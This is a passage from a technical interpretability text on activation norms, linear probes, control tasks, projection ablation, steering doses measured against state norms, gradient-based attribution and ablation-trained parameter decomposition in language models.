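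Zhang and colleagues argue that choosing the cached state with the highest cosine also maximizes the new norm. That is true only if the cached states have equal norms. With λ = 1 and a state of norm 100, adding a vector of norm 200 at a cosine of 0.9 gives a norm of 293, while adding one of norm 400 at a cosine of 0.6 gives 467. The rule selects the first vector because its cosine is higher.

Without steering, choosing the answer with the highest norm score almost always beat the average answer. In the paper's tests of combined methods, choosing among steered answers the same way gave lower accuracy than steering alone on all seven benchmarks in both models. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 71.15% to 67.64% for Qwen3-4B, and on AIME 2024 it fell from 51.67% to 36.67% for the Llama model. If the figures for steering alone are averages over several answers, as the paper's general protocol suggests,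 then picking a steered answer by norm was worse than picking one at random.

Zhang and colleagues seem right to suggest that steering disturbs the norms on which selection depends. The norm may go with good answers when the model produces it by itself, but raising it artificially breaks the link. We would expect this if the norm were only a by-product of good reasoning.

### Decodable information and used information

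The standard objection to probes is that a model may not use what a probe can decode. A state might contain the language of the prompt, the length of the last sentence and the writer's likely age, and the answer might depend on none of them. For example, Jain and colleagues could decode sycophancy directions perfectly, but removing them had little effect.

Probes are flexible enough to overfit. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier with an offset can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 states, as long as the states are in general position. Testing on new examples detects this kind of overfitting, but it doesn't detect a probe that has only learned which words occur. To check for that, researchers use a control task. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep it the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by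 recognising the words. If a probe for nouns and verbs scores 95% and its control scores 92%, most of the 95% could come from memorised words. If the control scored 55%, memorisation would be a much less likely explanation.

A norm has no parameters to fit, so unlike a trained probe, it can't memorise labels. It can still vary with word type. Neither a norm nor a good score on a control task shows that later blocks use the information.

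That requires an intervention. The usual one removes the state's projection on the probe direction:

h′ = h − (v·h) v

where v has length 1. The reading of h′ on v is then zero. To avoid an unusual value, one can instead set the reading to its average over many inputs. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, either it doesn't use that direction or it can get the same information elsewhere, from another direction, another token or a later layer.

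The choice between the two kinds of probe matters when a researcher removes a probe's direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the logistic-regression weights typically have a cosine of 0.30 with the difference of class means, so removing their direction leaves √(1 − 0.30²), or 95%, of the length of that difference. At a cosine of 0.23, it leaves 97%. Unchanged behaviour would then be only weak evidence against causal importance, because the two classes of states still differ almost as much as before.

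A positive result needs a control for the size of the change. Removing v from state B subtracts a vector of length 12, whereas removing B's projection on a random direction subtracts one of length 0.25 on average. Removing v would therefore probably do more damage than this control even if the model never used v. A fair control subtracts a vector of length 12 in a random direction.

Even then the two changes aren't quite equal. Removing the projection shortens B from 20 to 16 and turns it by 37 degrees. Subtracting a random vector of length 12, which will be almost at right angles to B, lengthens B to 23.3 and turns it by 31 degrees. After normalisation, the content that the intervention didn't touch is 25% larger than before if the projection was removed, and 14% smaller if the random vector was subtracted. Scaling both states back to length 20 before the next write prevents their difference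 in length from affecting how far later writes turn them.

*Confidence Without Cause* shows how much a measured effect can depend on the choice of control. Its main knockout had about ninety times the effect of a random-direction control, but only three to five times the effect of controls that used a random site or a donor. The smaller ratios still reflect a real effect, and they are probably a better estimate of how specific the intervention was.

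Steering experiments raise the same issue from the other side, because adding enough of almost any vector will change the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore compares its doses with the norm of the state that receives them. In the main experiment, the researchers add a vector αv just before the final normalisation. Since

RMSNorm(h + αv) = RMSNorm(h/|h| + (α/|h|) v)

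only the ratio α/|h| matters for a given starting direction. A dose of 500 was at most 0.39 times the state's norm, one of 1,500 was about equal to it, and doses of 2,000 to 3,000 were around 1.9 times as large. At right angles to the state, these ratios would turn it by up to 21 degrees, about 45 degrees and about 62 degrees. As the dose grows further, the original state hardly contributes, and the model produces whatever v itself translates into. A very large dose can therefore reveal what v would make the model write, but not whether the model normally uses v to decide. The state's norm has a clear role in these experiments as the yardstick for the dose.

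### Scores that predict an intervention

The labels for a probe come from people or benchmarks, and they needn't match anything the model depends on. Another approach derives the score from the model's output. Gradient times activation uses the first-order estimate from the discussion of attribution patching, with the whole state as the change. If g is the gradient of an output score M with respect to h, then

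M(h) − M(0) ≈ g·h

This is also a dot product with a direction, but the direction comes from the model and is different for every input.

The same formula connects probes with causal effects. Removing the projection on v changes the state by −(v·h)v, so the estimated change in the output is

−(v·h)(g·v)

Removing the projection should change the output score by about the probe's reading times g·v, the output's sensitivity to the probe's direction. State B has a reading of 12, so the change should be about 0.6 if g·v is 0.05 but only 0.012 if g·v is 0.001, even though the property is equally decodable in both cases. State A's norm is five times as large as State B's, but its reading is 1, so the change would be 0.05 even at the higher sensitivity.

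Checking g·v is a quick way to find probe directions worth testing properly. It has the same weaknesses as attribution patching, which can badly misestimate the effects of large changes, so a value near zero doesn't prove that v has no effect on the model's output.

A more ambitious option is to train a score on actual ablations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this for a model's weights. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of simple subcomponents, so that for an input activation a

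W a ≈ U₁(V₁·a) + U₂(V₂·a) + …

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activation a with one direction, V, and writes the result along another direction, U. It is in effect a directional probe built into the model. If V is orthogonal to a, the subcomponent outputs zero, whatever the length of a. In a model that normalises the state before each block, normalisation removes the original length of a before the block's first matrices receive it.

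A large reading isn't sufficient either, because the subcomponent may write to a neuron that stays switched off, in which case nothing later in the model changes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define importance by ablation. For each input, their method looks for the smallest set of subcomponents needed to produce the model's output. The output must stay the same when any combination of the others is partly or fully ablated. Trying every combination is impossible, so the training procedure searches for the ones that change the output most. This guards against cases where other components compensate for an ablated one, which can hide its importance in ordinary ablation.

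A norm takes one line of code to compute, while this method needs a long training process for every model. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and could use the result to rewrite by hand part of the computation behind the model's predictions about emotions.

Such a decomposition could also fill a gap in norm research by measuring computational load without relying on the text or the difficulty of the problem. One could count how many subcomponents the model needs to process each token, then check whether tokens with larger norms need more, comparing only occurrences of the same word at the same layer. A strong relationship would be better evidence for "reasoning intensity" than a correlation with SAE features, because the count is based on how removing parts of the model changes its output. The result would still need checking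 in larger models, since a four-layer network may do little that counts as reasoning.
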